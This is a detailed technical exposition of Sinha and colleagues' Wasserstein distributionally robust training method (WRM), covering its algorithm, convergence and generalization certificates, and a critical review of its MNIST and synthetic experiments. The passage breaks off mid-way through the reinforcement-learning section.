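For any smooth loss and the same cost, strong concavity also limits the movement of each input. The worst-case point lies within ‖∇_z ℓ(θ; z₀)‖/(γ − L) of z₀. When γ is large, the adversary moves z₀ by approximately ∇_z ℓ(θ; z₀)/γ, and the surrogate is approximately

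ℓ(θ; z₀) + ‖∇_z ℓ(θ; z₀)‖²/(2γ).

This is the fixed-penalty counterpart of the gradient-norm approximation for small budgets. The full method evaluates the loss at the perturbed input, so it also accounts for how the gradient changes between the original and perturbed inputs.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues repeats the following steps T times, with t as the counter.

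1. Draw an example zᵗ from the training data.
2. Starting from zᵗ, run gradient ascent on ℓ(θᵗ; z) − γ c(z, zᵗ) until it reaches a point ẑᵗ whose value is within ε of the maximum.
3. Update the parameters at the perturbed example: θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − αₜ ∇_θ ℓ(θᵗ; ẑᵗ), where αₜ is the step size. If the new parameters lie outside the permitted set, replace them with the nearest permitted ones.

They call a model trained this way WRM. Training with their TensorFlow implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. Most of the extra time goes into the ascent steps, each of which needs a gradient of the network with respect to its input.

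It may seem odd that the update contains no term for the adversary's reaction. Changing θ also changes the worst-case point z*(θ), and so one might expect to have to differentiate through the inner search. The chain rule explains why this is unnecessary. If z* lies in the interior of the permitted inputs, the derivative of φ_γ(θ; z₀) has two parts: the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at z*, and the derivative of z* with respect to θ multiplied by ∇f(z*). Because z* maximises f, the gradient ∇f(z*) is zero and the second part vanishes. The transport cost does not depend on θ and contributes nothing directly. Hence

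∇_θ φ_γ(θ; z₀) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; z*(θ)).

This is an instance of the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem. It holds even if z* is at the edge of the permitted range, but it requires a single maximiser. If two points tie for the maximum, the surrogate can have a kink in θ, and the gradient at either point gives only the slope on one side.

We can check the formula by adding a parameter to the quadratic example. Let ℓ(θ; z) = θz²/2, again with z₀ = 1. The worst-case point is γ/(γ − θ), and the surrogate is θγ/(2(γ − θ)), whose derivative with respect to θ is γ²/(2(γ − θ)²). The gradient of the loss itself is z²/2, which equals this derivative at the worst-case point. For θ = 1 and γ = 2, both equal 2. At the original input the gradient is only ½, so a gradient step of the same step size reduces θ by four times as much when it uses the perturbed input.

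### Convergence

If the loss is convex in θ and γ is large enough for the inner problem to be concave, known methods approach the minimum of F at rate 1/√T. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, and for this case Sinha and colleagues prove that the gradient of F becomes small on average. The algorithm may therefore end near a point that is not the global minimum, as can also happen in ordinary training.

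Their theorem uses squared Euclidean norms and four Lipschitz constants. Besides L, there is L_θθ for the rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the parameters, L_θz for the rate at which it changes with the input, and L_zθ for the rate at which the input gradient changes with the parameters. If γ > L, a change of size d in the parameters moves the worst-case point by at most L_zθ d/(γ − L). The gradient of the surrogate is then Lipschitz in θ with constant

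L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L).

Let Δ be an upper bound on F(θ⁰) − inf F, and let σ² bound the average squared difference between ∇F(θ) and the surrogate gradient for a single random example. In their 2020 revision, Sinha and colleagues take a constant step size α = √(Δ/(L_φ T σ²)) and prove that, for T ≥ L_φ Δ/σ²,

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇F(θᵗ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(L_φ Δ/T) + 4L_θz² ε/(γ − L).

(The 2018 version has smaller constants and no minimum for T. Its proof understates by a factor of two how large the squared distance between ẑᵗ and the true maximiser can be.)

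The term with T matches the standard rate for stochastic gradient methods on smooth nonconvex functions. It bounds the squared gradient, so halving the bound on the gradient's typical size takes 16 times as many steps. The term with ε comes from stopping the inner search early, and it does not shrink with longer training because it does not depend on T. Taking more ascent steps in the inner search reduces this term, usually with little extra computation, because ascent converges quickly on a strongly concave function.

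Both terms grow as γ approaches L. If all four Lipschitz constants are 1, reducing γ from 2 to 1.1 raises L_φ from 2 to 11, so keeping the same bound on the T term requires 5.5 times as many steps. The error from inexact maximisation rises from 4ε to 40ε.

The theorem assumes that the four constants hold for every parameter vector, with no restriction on the size of the weights. Even logistic regression violates this assumption, because L = ‖θ‖²/4 grows without limit as the weights grow. In practice, L needs to stay below γ only for the weights reached during training. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking this approximately by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This helps, but the loss may curve more sharply a short distance from those examples, in the region that the inner search must also cover.

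### Keeping the labels fixed

The experiments use the cost introduced earlier that makes any change of label infinitely expensive. The surrogate becomes

φ_γ(θ; (x₀, y₀)) = sup over x of { ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − γ c_x(x, x₀) }.

The infinite cost causes no numerical difficulty, because the program keeps each label fixed. Sinha and colleagues restate their assumptions and convergence theorem for this case. The loss has to be smooth in x only, and c_x has to be 1-strongly convex in its destination.

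### Why ReLU networks fall outside the guarantee

Many neural networks apply the function max(0, t), called a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, to the output of each internal unit. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so the gradient of a loss built from ReLUs generally has jumps too. A gradient with jumps is not Lipschitz for any L, so no finite γ meets the condition for strong concavity.

Gradient ascent can miss the maximum even with a single ReLU. Let the loss be max(0, z) and the cost half the squared distance, with γ = 10 and z₀ = −0.04. Staying at z₀ gives a penalised loss of 0, while moving to 0.06 gives 0.06 − 10 · 0.1²/2 = 0.01. Gradient ascent started at z₀ stays there because the gradient is zero. Every γ has an interval of starting points from which ascent misses the maximum, and this interval shrinks as γ grows. In a deep network, the kinks of many units divide the input space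 into many regions, and a search may have to cross several of them.

Sinha and colleagues support this with a proof, which they attribute essentially to Katz and co-authors, that computing the largest loss under permitted perturbations is *NP-hard* for ReLU networks. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. Katz and co-authors showed how to encode such a list in the weights of a ReLU network, so that deciding whether some permitted perturbation raises the loss above a given level also solves the 3-SAT problem. Computing the largest loss would settle this, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

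The result concerns perturbations confined to a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each input coordinate, so it does not directly apply to φ_γ, which replaces the limits with a penalty. It also shows only that some choices of weights lead to hard problems, and trained networks may well be easier. But it does rule out a fast method for all ReLU networks, unless every problem in that large class is easy.

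Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations instead, such as sigmoids or the *exponential linear unit* (ELU). With its usual scale, the ELU equals t for t > 0 and eᵗ − 1 for t ≤ 0. Its slope is eᵗ on the left and 1 on the right, so the two pieces join without a kink and the slope changes at a rate of at most 1. If an ELU replaces the ReLU in the example, the inner problem is strongly concave for every γ above 1. The slope at z₀ = −0.04 is 0.96, so gradient ascent moves right to the maximum at 0.06.

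With smooth activations, L is finite for given weights, so the search is reliable for some γ. But an ELU with large weights in front of it behaves much like a ReLU. L can then be far above any penalty one would want to use, and the inner problem may still be hard.

### The infinity-norm cost

Pointwise attacks usually limit the largest change in any pixel, which is the infinity norm of the perturbation. Sinha and colleagues note that their convergence theorem does not apply when the transport cost is the square of this norm, because the squared norm is not strongly convex. For example, in two dimensions, the cost of moving from the origin to (1, s) is 1 for every s between −1 and 1. If the loss curves upwards in s, subtracting γ times the cost leaves it curving upwards along this segment, whatever the value of γ.

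Plain gradient ascent also works poorly with this cost. The gradient of the squared infinity norm is nonzero only in the coordinates with the largest change, often a single pixel, so each step takes the penalty into account for very few pixels. As a heuristic, Sinha and colleagues propose a *proximal* method that alternates between two operations. It takes an ordinary gradient step to raise the loss, and then reduces every pixel change larger than a threshold β to exactly β. To find β, let λ be the step size, and let vᵢ be the size of the change in pixel i after the gradient step. The threshold solves

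Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ − β) = 2γλβ.

For changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 2γλ = 2, the threshold is 0.2, so the method cuts the first two changes to 0.2 and leaves the third alone. The paper's formula for β has a misprint in the denominator, which should be 2γλ + j when the method cuts j changes, as the last line of the proof implies. The method handles the penalty correctly but does not address local maxima of the loss.

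The main method keeps the squared Euclidean cost, which favours larger changes to a few influential pixels over small changes to all of them.

### Penalty against hard constraint

Training with PGD differs from WRM mainly in the inner search, where PGD uses a maximum distance ε instead of a penalty. WRM has no maximum distance, but its penalty pulls the input back towards the original more strongly as the input moves away.

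To compare the two adversaries, we add a second data point to the quadratic example at z₀ = 0.1, where the loss is flatter. With γ = 2, the penalised adversary moves the point at 1 to 2 and the point at 0.1 only to 0.2. A pointwise adversary with a maximum distance of 1 moves both by the full distance, to 2 and 1.1. The penalised adversary thus moves points further where the loss is steeper, as we would expect from a distributional adversary with a shared budget.

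The search can also fail under the hard constraint in cases where it succeeds under the penalty. For the point at 0.1, the permitted interval runs from −0.9 to 1.1, and the loss has a local maximum at each end, 0.405 at −0.9 and 0.605 at 1.1. PGD from an unlucky random start would stop at the lower one. With γ = 2, the penalised problem has only one maximum, at 0.2.

One can nevertheless read a Euclidean hard constraint as a set of penalties. Suppose PGD finds a worst input x* on the edge of the ball of radius ε around x₀. At such a point the gradient of the loss points directly away from x₀, and x* is also a stationary point of the problem with cost ½‖x − x₀‖² and penalty

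‖∇ₓ ℓ(θ; (x*, y))‖/ε.

PGD therefore amounts to giving each image its own penalty coefficient, chosen so that the image moves exactly ε, whereas WRM uses the same coefficient for all images and lets the distances differ. If PGD's coefficient at x* exceeds L, the penalised loss is strongly concave, so x* is the true maximum over the ball. In the example the coefficient is 1.1 at the right-hand end and 0.9 at the left-hand end, and L is 1, so the test correctly accepts only the right-hand end, where the loss is higher. A smooth loss thus helps PGD as well, provided that the gradient is large compared with Lε. PGD loses this guarantee for images around which the loss is nearly flat, while in WRM a single γ > L ensures strong concavity for every image.

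This advantage disappears if the user wants more robustness than a penalty γ above L allows. With a smaller γ, the WRM search can also stop at a poor local maximum, and Sinha and colleagues say that their method is then a heuristic like the others.

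## What the certificate guarantees and what it does not

Training with a fixed penalty leaves open how large a budget the finished model can withstand, and whether its robustness extends beyond the training examples. Sinha and colleagues address both questions with an upper bound on worst-case loss that one can compute after training. In this section P₀ is the population distribution, which produced the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, so the ambiguity set is now centred on the population and not on the sample. Assume that the loss never exceeds M in absolute value. Then for any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the training examples,

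sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + εₙ(t)

for all parameters θ, budgets ρ ≥ 0 and penalties γ ≥ 0 at once. The first two terms on the right are the certificate, and one can compute them from the training data. The statistical error term εₙ(t) shrinks like 1/√n and depends on how rich the class of models is.

### From the sample to the population

Weak duality holds for every baseline, so it holds for the population:

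sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; Z)].

We cannot compute the average on the right because P₀ is unknown. We still have to show that the average of φ_γ over the sample is not much lower than this average.

Suppose a single θ and a single γ are chosen before seeing the data, and the loss lies between 0 and M, as cross-entropy does when pixel values and weights have fixed limits. The surrogate then lies in the same range, because it is at least the loss at the original point and at most the largest possible loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities with a limited range, the surrogate's population average exceeds its sample average by more than M√(t/(2n)) with probability at most e^(−t).

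But training chooses θ by looking at the sample, and it favours parameters whose average happens to be low there. The bound must therefore hold for all θ simultaneously. If there were only N possible parameter vectors, we could apply Hoeffding's inequality to each and add up the failure probabilities, which replaces t by t + log N. A neural network has infinitely many, so one approximates them by a finite list. The *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of loss functions such that every loss function in the class lies within ε of one of them at every possible input z. If two losses differ by at most ε everywhere, their surrogates also differ by at most ε, because the penalised losses are that close at every destination. Hence, for all θ at once,

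E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; Z)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + 2ε + M√((t + log N(ε))/(2n)).

The infinite-dimensional choice of a distribution adds nothing to this complexity. The covering number is that of the ordinary losses, as in the analysis of empirical risk minimisation. Sinha and colleagues use a sharper version of the argument that combines covers at all scales, and their error term is

εₙ(t) = b₁ (M/√n) ∫ from 0 to 1 of √(log N(Mε)) dε + b₂ M √(t/n),

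with numerical constants b₁ and b₂. (The 2018 version prints γ√M where the first M stands here. That must be a slip, since the error has to scale with the units of the loss.)

Their proof treats one penalty γ at a time, although the theorem covers all of them. A finite grid of penalties extends the proof to every γ. The population average of φ_γ falls as γ grows, so a grid of about M/ε penalties is enough to make it drop by at most ε between neighbours. For a γ between two grid points, the population average is at most ε above its value at the next larger grid point, and the sample average is at least its value at that same point. The grid multiplies the number of cases by M/ε, which adds only log(M/ε) to log N(ε). *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) instead proves that the best penalty for the sample exceeds a positive lower bound with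 high probability.

No step required the ball around the sample to contain P₀, so one can use the whole budget ρ for changes away from the population. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) instead uses the budget to cover sampling error. If the ball around the sample has a radius of order √(d/n), where d measures the size of the model class, the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the ordinary population loss up to a smaller remainder.

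### The achieved budget

Write T(zᵢ) for the point, unique under strong concavity, to which the adversary moves zᵢ at penalty γ. The achieved budget is the average cost of these moves,

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ c(T(zᵢ), zᵢ).

By definition, φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) = ℓ(θ; T(zᵢ)) − γ c(T(zᵢ), zᵢ). Averaging over the examples and adding γρ̂ cancels the transport costs:

γρ̂ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; T(zᵢ)).

At the budget ρ̂, the certificate equals the average loss on the perturbed examples. Those examples form a distribution that the adversary can reach from the sample with budget ρ̂, so no valid bound on the worst case around the sample could be lower. Uniform convergence in the opposite direction implies that the certificate at ρ̂ exceeds the true worst case around the population distribution by at most about 2εₙ(t).

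In the previous section's quadratic example, the achieved budget at γ = 2 is 0.5 and the certificate is 2 · 0.5 + 1 = 2, which is the loss at the perturbed point z = 2. At γ = 1.5, the achieved budget is 2 and the certificate is 1.5 · 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is the loss at z = 3.

We can also evaluate the γ = 2 certificate, 2ρ + 1, at other budgets and see how far it exceeds the exact worst case, which in this example is ½(1 + √(2ρ))².

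| Budget ρ | Exact worst case | Certificate at γ = 2 | Certificate at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 17 | 13.5 |

Each certificate is a straight line in ρ that touches the concave curve of exact values at its own achieved budget and lies above it elsewhere. The theorem holds for all penalties at once, so one can compute a finished model's certificate for several values of γ and use the lowest, without retraining. But the tightest bounds for large budgets require small penalties, and the inner search is no longer reliable below the strong-concavity threshold. If 1.5 were the smallest trusted penalty here, the best available bound for ρ = 8 would be 13.5 instead of 12.5.

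A model can have a small achieved budget ρ̂ without being fragile. When the transport cost is half the squared distance and the penalty γ is large, ρ̂ is about the average of g²/(2γ²), where g is the size of the loss gradient at each example. At the same penalty, a model with gradients half as large has an achieved budget about a quarter as large, because the adversary moves each example about half as far. Comparisons between models should therefore use their certificates at the same ρ.

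### Whether the achieved budget carries over to new data

The perturbations of the training examples might be untypical of those on fresh data, since training has shaped the loss around these particular examples. Sinha and colleagues rule this out for large samples. Let ρ̄(θ) be the population average of c(T(Z), Z), that is, the transport cost the same adversary would spend on the population. Suppose that γ > L, that no input has norm above M_z, and that the cost changes by at most L_c per unit of distance. Then for every s > 0,

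Pr( |ρ̂(θ) − ρ̄(θ)| ≥ s for some θ ) ≤ 2 N(Θ, r) exp(−ns²/(32 L_c² M_z²)), with r = (γ − L)s/(4 L_c L_zθ).

Here N(Θ, r) is the number of parameter vectors needed to have one within distance r of every permitted θ, and L_zθ is, as before, the rate at which the input gradient changes with the parameters. (The printed theorem uses one letter for both the deviation s and the confidence level. This is the form that its proof reaches.)

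The proof reuses a bound from the convergence analysis, which shows that a change of size u in θ shifts T(z) by at most L_zθ u/(γ − L). The cost of moving z to T(z) therefore changes by at most L_c times that amount, so the proof only needs to control the costs for a finite list of parameter vectors. Hoeffding's inequality does this because the cost of a move is at most 2L_c M_z. A second version of the theorem drops the condition on the cost and instead assumes that the loss is bounded and changes by at most γL_c per unit of distance. The adversary can then gain at most M from a move, so it never chooses one whose cost exceeds M/γ.

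For d parameters, the deviation falls as √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. As γ approaches L, the worst-case points change more with θ, so the list of parameter values covering Θ must be finer. Halving γ − L increases log N(Θ, r) by at most 0.7 per network parameter.

This result concerns distances and does not bound any loss. It shows that, with enough data, the certificate covers a ball of positive size, because ρ̄(θ) is zero only if the loss is flat around almost every input. It compares training and population at the same penalty. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead fixes the attack budget, and reports that robustness to a given budget on test data typically requires a larger budget in training, and that too large a training budget can harm performance on unaltered data.

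### The size of the statistical error

The error term is harmless in principle and enormous in practice. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the parameters, and the permitted set of d-dimensional parameter vectors has diameter D, the covering number satisfies

log N(ε) ≤ d log(1 + KD/ε).

For a network with a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with illustrative values M = 10, KD = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, log N(ε) is about 9.9 million, and the simple version of the bound derived above has an error of about 91. The loss never exceeds 10, so this guarantee is weaker than the trivial bound of 10. Reducing the square-root term to 0.1 would take about 50 billion examples. Even for a network with only 1,000 parameters, the bound has an error of about 3, which is more than the loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten digits (2.3).

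Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and that covering numbers can become prohibitive for deep networks. They reply that the theorem, as is usual in learning theory, is meant to explain how the method behaves and to give some confidence that it will work with enough data. They also note that most guarantees for deep learning at the time had the same weakness, and that more refined measures of complexity, such as ones based on margins, could replace the covering numbers. This is a fair defence of the theorem as an explanation, but it does not help someone decide whether to deploy a particular network. For that decision, Sinha and colleagues offer a bound that avoids covering numbers.

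### A bound for the test sample

Duality applies to any baseline, including the empirical distribution of m test examples. For all γ and ρ,

(1/m) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; z) : c(z, zᵢ) ≤ ρ }

≤ sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P_test) ≤ ρ }

≤ γρ + (1/m) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ).

The first line is the average loss under a pointwise adversary that can perturb each example at a transport cost of up to ρ. The first inequality holds because the distributional adversary is at least as strong. With squared distance as the cost, the right-hand side bounds the average loss under any attack that moves each test image by at most √ρ.

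This bound involves no probability, and it holds for models of any size and for unbounded losses. But it concerns only the examples in the test set. If their labels are unknown, Sinha and colleagues suggest using the model's predicted labels instead. The bound then measures how stable the predictions are, whether or not they are correct.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality once more extends the bound to the population, provided that the test examples are drawn independently from P₀ and were not used in training. The parameters are then fixed before the test data are seen, so the bound needs no covering number. For a penalty fixed in advance, the population bound is the test-set bound plus M√(t/(2m)). With M = 10, 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the added term is about 0.15, instead of 91. Trying 20 penalties and keeping the best raises it to about 0.2. Covering numbers therefore make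 it hard to predict how robust a network will be before testing it, but they are much less of an obstacle to certifying an existing network. M must still be a proven limit on the loss, and for an unrestricted network that limit may be far above 10.

### From average loss to error rate

A user usually cares about wrong labels more than about cross-entropy. If a classifier gets an input wrong, some incorrect label has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most ½. The cross-entropy loss is then at least log 2, about 0.693. Every error thus contributes at least log 2 to the total loss, and correct predictions contribute at least zero, so

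worst-case error rate ≤ (worst-case expected loss)/log 2.

A certificate of 0.05 guarantees an error rate of at most 7.2% for every distribution within the budget, but a certificate of 0.693 or more does not limit the error rate.

The conversion from loss to error rate can be very loose. In the earlier logistic example with a single data point of margin 2, a dual norm of 5 and a budget of 0.1, the worst-case loss of 0.627 gives an error rate of at most 90%. But the point lies 2/5 = 0.4 from the decision boundary, so a budget of 0.1 can move at most a quarter of the probability across it, and the true worst-case error is 25%. The logistic loss rises most when a little probability moves very far, which causes few errors. The bound also does not indicate which inputs are at risk, since an average loss of 0.05 may come from small losses everywhere or from a few very large ones.

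### When the computed maximum is too low

All these bounds require the true maximum φ_γ. An incomplete search underestimates it and so makes the certificate look better than it should.

If the penalised loss f is strongly concave with a known constant γ − L throughout the permitted region, this is easy to repair. Strong concavity implies

φ_γ(θ; z₀) ≤ f(ẑ) + ‖∇f(ẑ)‖²/(2(γ − L))

for whatever point ẑ the search has reached. In the quadratic example with γ = 2, suppose the search stops at 1.9 instead of 2. The value there is 0.995, the gradient is 0.1, and the correction is 0.005, which recovers the true maximum of 1.

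For a deep network, it is hard to know whether f is concave throughout the region. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that uses second derivatives at the training points, but this does not prove it is.

A loss in one dimension shows how badly this can go wrong. Let

ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(z − 1))),

which is almost zero until z comes close to 1 and then climbs steeply towards 1. Put all the data at 0 and let the cost be half the squared distance, with γ = 1. The second derivative of the loss at 0 is below one millionth, so the check passes easily. Gradient ascent barely moves because the gradient there is also tiny, and it reports a surrogate of practically zero. The true surrogate is about 0.293, which the adversary attains by jumping to about 1.135. For a budget of 0.1, the computed certificate is 0.1. Yet an adversary who moves 16% of the probability to 1.115 spends exactly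 that budget and causes an expected loss of 0.146. The supposed guarantee is false. Near z = 1 the second derivative reaches about 38, so only a penalty above 38 would have satisfied the actual condition.

Trained networks need not contain cliffs like this one, and adversarial training tends to smooth them out near the data. This gives reason to expect the computed value to be nearly right, but proving it requires an upper limit on L over the whole region. One can derive such limits from the weights, but they multiply from layer to layer and soon exceed any penalty of practical interest. The search may also miss the maximum where concavity fails. Sinha and colleagues report strong concavity for 98% of the training images in their main MNIST experiment. For the remaining 2%, one could replace φ_γ by the limit M and still have a valid bound. With M = 10, this would add at most 0.2 to the certificate.

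### Comparison with certificates for single inputs

Most certified defences guarantee that no perturbation of a given input smaller than a stated distance changes its predicted label. A user can obtain such a certificate for each new input without knowing its true label, and can reject inputs whose certified distance is too small. The prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate establishes only that it is stable. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this fixed limit on each input's perturbation with a limit on the Wasserstein shift of the whole distribution, and bounds accuracy under the distribution-wide limit for classifiers that randomise their inputs. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) bounds the worst-case loss of similar classifiers.

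The two kinds of guarantee are closer than they look. From the definition of φ_γ,

ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) for every z.

If the right-hand side is below log 2, the classifier assigns the correct label to z. Therefore, no perturbation with a transport cost below (log 2 − φ_γ(θ; z₀))/γ can cause an error. This certifies a single input using the quantity that the training method already computes.

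The certificate is cautious. One example is a logistic classifier with weights of Euclidean norm 5, the cost ½‖x − x₀‖² and γ = 12.5, which is twice the threshold for strong concavity. For an input with margin 4, the surrogate is about 0.018 and the certified distance is about 0.33, but the decision boundary is 0.8 away. This happens because the penalty has to be large enough to keep the search reliable everywhere, and a large penalty makes the bound rise quickly with distance.

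Single-input certificates also yield a distributional one. Suppose we have a proven lower limit on the cost of causing an error for each test example. An adversary who could cause errors at these lower costs would be at least as strong as the real one, so allocating the budget to the examples with the lowest limits first gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case error rate. In the earlier example with five points, the true costs were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and a budget of 0.04 gave a worst-case error of 50%. If the proven limits are only half the true costs, the same budget covers the first three points and a fifth of the fourth, and the bound rises to 64%.

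## What the original experiments showed

Sinha and colleagues tested WRM on an artificial dataset with two inputs, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The models were small, and the results date from 2017 and 2018.

In both classification tasks, Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with ERM as the baseline and with the fast gradient method. On MNIST they also compared it with the iterated fast gradient method and PGD. The other adversarial methods trained against perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε. On MNIST, every iterative method, including WRM, took 15 inner steps, both in training and in attacks. To make the methods comparable, Sinha and colleagues first trained WRM at a chosen penalty γ, measured its achieved budget ρ̂, and then set ε = √ρ̂ for the other adversarial methods. Because the transport cost was squared Euclidean distance,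 the training perturbations had about the same root mean square length for every adversarial method.

### Two classes separated by an empty ring

Sinha and colleagues drew artificial inputs from a standard normal distribution in the plane and labelled each point by whether it lay more than √2 from the origin. They then deleted all points between 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, which left an empty ring between the classes and about 70% of the remaining data in the inner class. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 4 and 2 units, using ReLU and ELU activations in separate versions. They set the penalty γ to 2, which made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data for the ELU version.

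Any boundary within the ring classifies all the data correctly, but some are more robust than others. The normal density implies about 1.8 times as much probability per unit of distance at the ring's inner edge as at its outer edge. An adversary facing a boundary halfway across would therefore do most of its damage by pushing inner points outwards, so a robust classifier should place the boundary further out.

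WRM did so with both activations, compared with ERM and the fast gradient method. With ELUs, its boundary was also symmetric around the origin, while the other two methods' boundaries were lopsided. WRM's boundary was lopsided with ReLUs too, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the missing guarantee. At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A ReLU network's boundary consists of straight pieces, and a network this small has few of them, so the boundary cannot be a circle under any training method. Comparing the training methods on the ELU network gives better evidence, though it is still a picture of one small problem.

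Sinha and colleagues also compared the certificate with worst-case losses on test data. For each of a range of penalties, they perturbed every test example with the inner search and recorded the average transport cost and the average loss, which gave one point on a curve of loss against budget. The certificate, computed from the training data, was almost equal to the measured loss near the achieved budget and lay above it at other budgets.

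Weak duality guarantees much of this agreement, so the plot mainly tests whether perturbations do more harm on unseen examples than on the training data. The plotted certificate left out the statistical error term εₙ(t), so the result suggests that the actual sampling error was small, even though its theoretical bound can be very large. The evidence is weaker at large budgets, where the search may miss the worst perturbations and the measured loss may therefore be too low.

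### MNIST under attack

The MNIST network had three convolutional layers, with filters of 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and 5 × 5 pixels and ELU activations, followed by a fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, 9.21, so γ was about 0.37. With this γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They repeated the certificate plot for this network, and the certificate again bounded the measured loss.

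Every method classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so training for this level of robustness reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Sinha and colleagues then attacked the models with PGD at increasing radii, measured in the Euclidean norm and in the infinity norm. All the adversarially trained models made fewer errors than the ERM model, and WRM made the fewest, even under the infinity norm, although its training used only the Euclidean cost. The same pattern appeared with the fast gradient method and its iterated variant.

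As in any test with PGD, these error rates are only lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve. A defence can look robust to a gradient attack if it makes the gradient so small that the attack hardly moves. Small gradients alone would not have stopped PGD in these tests, because the length of its steps did not depend on the size of the gradient.

Small gradients do matter for the second measure of robustness. Sinha and colleagues fixed the adversary's penalty at various levels and computed the average transport cost of the perturbations the adversary chose on the test set. A low cost means the adversary can gain little near the original images. The models' average costs differed by orders of magnitude, and WRM had the lowest at nearly all penalties.

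Those differences are smaller than they seem, because at a large penalty a hundredfold difference in transport cost corresponds to only a tenfold difference in gradients. The measure also depends on the network's confidence. In the earlier logistic example, with margin 2 and weights of norm 5, the gradient norm is 0.596. Tripling the weights does not move the decision boundary but lowers the gradient norm to about 0.037, so at a large enough penalty the transport cost falls by a factor of about 260. The measure describes how flat the loss is around the data, and the attack results are better evidence about misclassification.

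Sinha and colleagues also took an image of an 8 and lowered the adversary's penalty until each model misclassified it. The model trained with the iterated fast gradient method predicted a 2, the PGD model a 0, and the others a 3. For this and other digits, they judged that WRM's altered images consistently looked like the digits the model mistook them for, while the other models' images did so less often. If that is right, the WRM model's gradients point towards real features of other digits. But this was the researchers' own impression of a few examples, which they did not test on other viewers.

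They also trained WRM at several penalties and attacked all the models with the same penalised adversary. Performance worsened gradually when the adversary's penalty was lower than the model's training penalty. Lowering the training penalty improved robustness, but each reduction helped less than the last.

### Larger budgets and the infinity norm

Halving the MNIST penalty to about 0.18 took WRM beyond the range of its theory, because the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the training images. The differences between methods also became less clear. With a loss limit of 10, the repair described earlier for doubtful images could add about 1 to the certificate, which stops limiting the error rate once it reaches 0.693.

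In a further test, the rivals trained against infinity-norm attacks while WRM kept its Euclidean cost. Sinha and colleagues set the rivals' ε to the average of the largest pixel change in each of WRM's perturbations. With small training perturbations, WRM matched the rivals. With large ones, it made fewer errors on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks in either norm, but more errors under large attacks, especially in the infinity norm.

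The matching rule probably explains part of this result. A Euclidean adversary concentrates its changes on influential pixels, so its largest pixel change is big relative to the total. The rival models were then trained against an adversary that could change all 784 pixels by that amount, ε, giving a perturbation of Euclidean length 28ε. Training against much stronger perturbations would probably reduce accuracy somewhat on clean images and improve it under large attacks with any method. Sinha and colleagues also trained WRM with the squared infinity norm as its transport cost, using their proximal heuristic, and found similar trends.

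*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that WRM's guarantee does not hold for the infinity norm. This is true when that norm defines the transport cost, but a Euclidean certificate still covers very small infinity-norm attacks. A certificate that holds for perturbations of Euclidean length up to r also holds when every pixel changes by up to r/28. An attack with ε = 0.25, the size Goodfellow and colleagues used, can have a Euclidean length of 7, while the average image has a length of 9.21.

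Sinha and colleagues respond that large infinity-norm attacks can make an image unreadable to people, so defending against them offers little reassurance. They suggest that attacks concentrated on critical parts of an image may matter more. This is a reasonable criticism of the benchmark, but their experiments do not show that WRM resists such attacks when the budget is large.

### Balancing a pole

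The last experiment concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and updates it after every step. The robust version replaces the next state ŝ that the simulator produced with a nearby, less favourable state, the one that minimises

r(s) + λ max over a of Q(s, a) + γ c(s, ŝ),

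where r is the reward and λ is the discount applied to future rewards.

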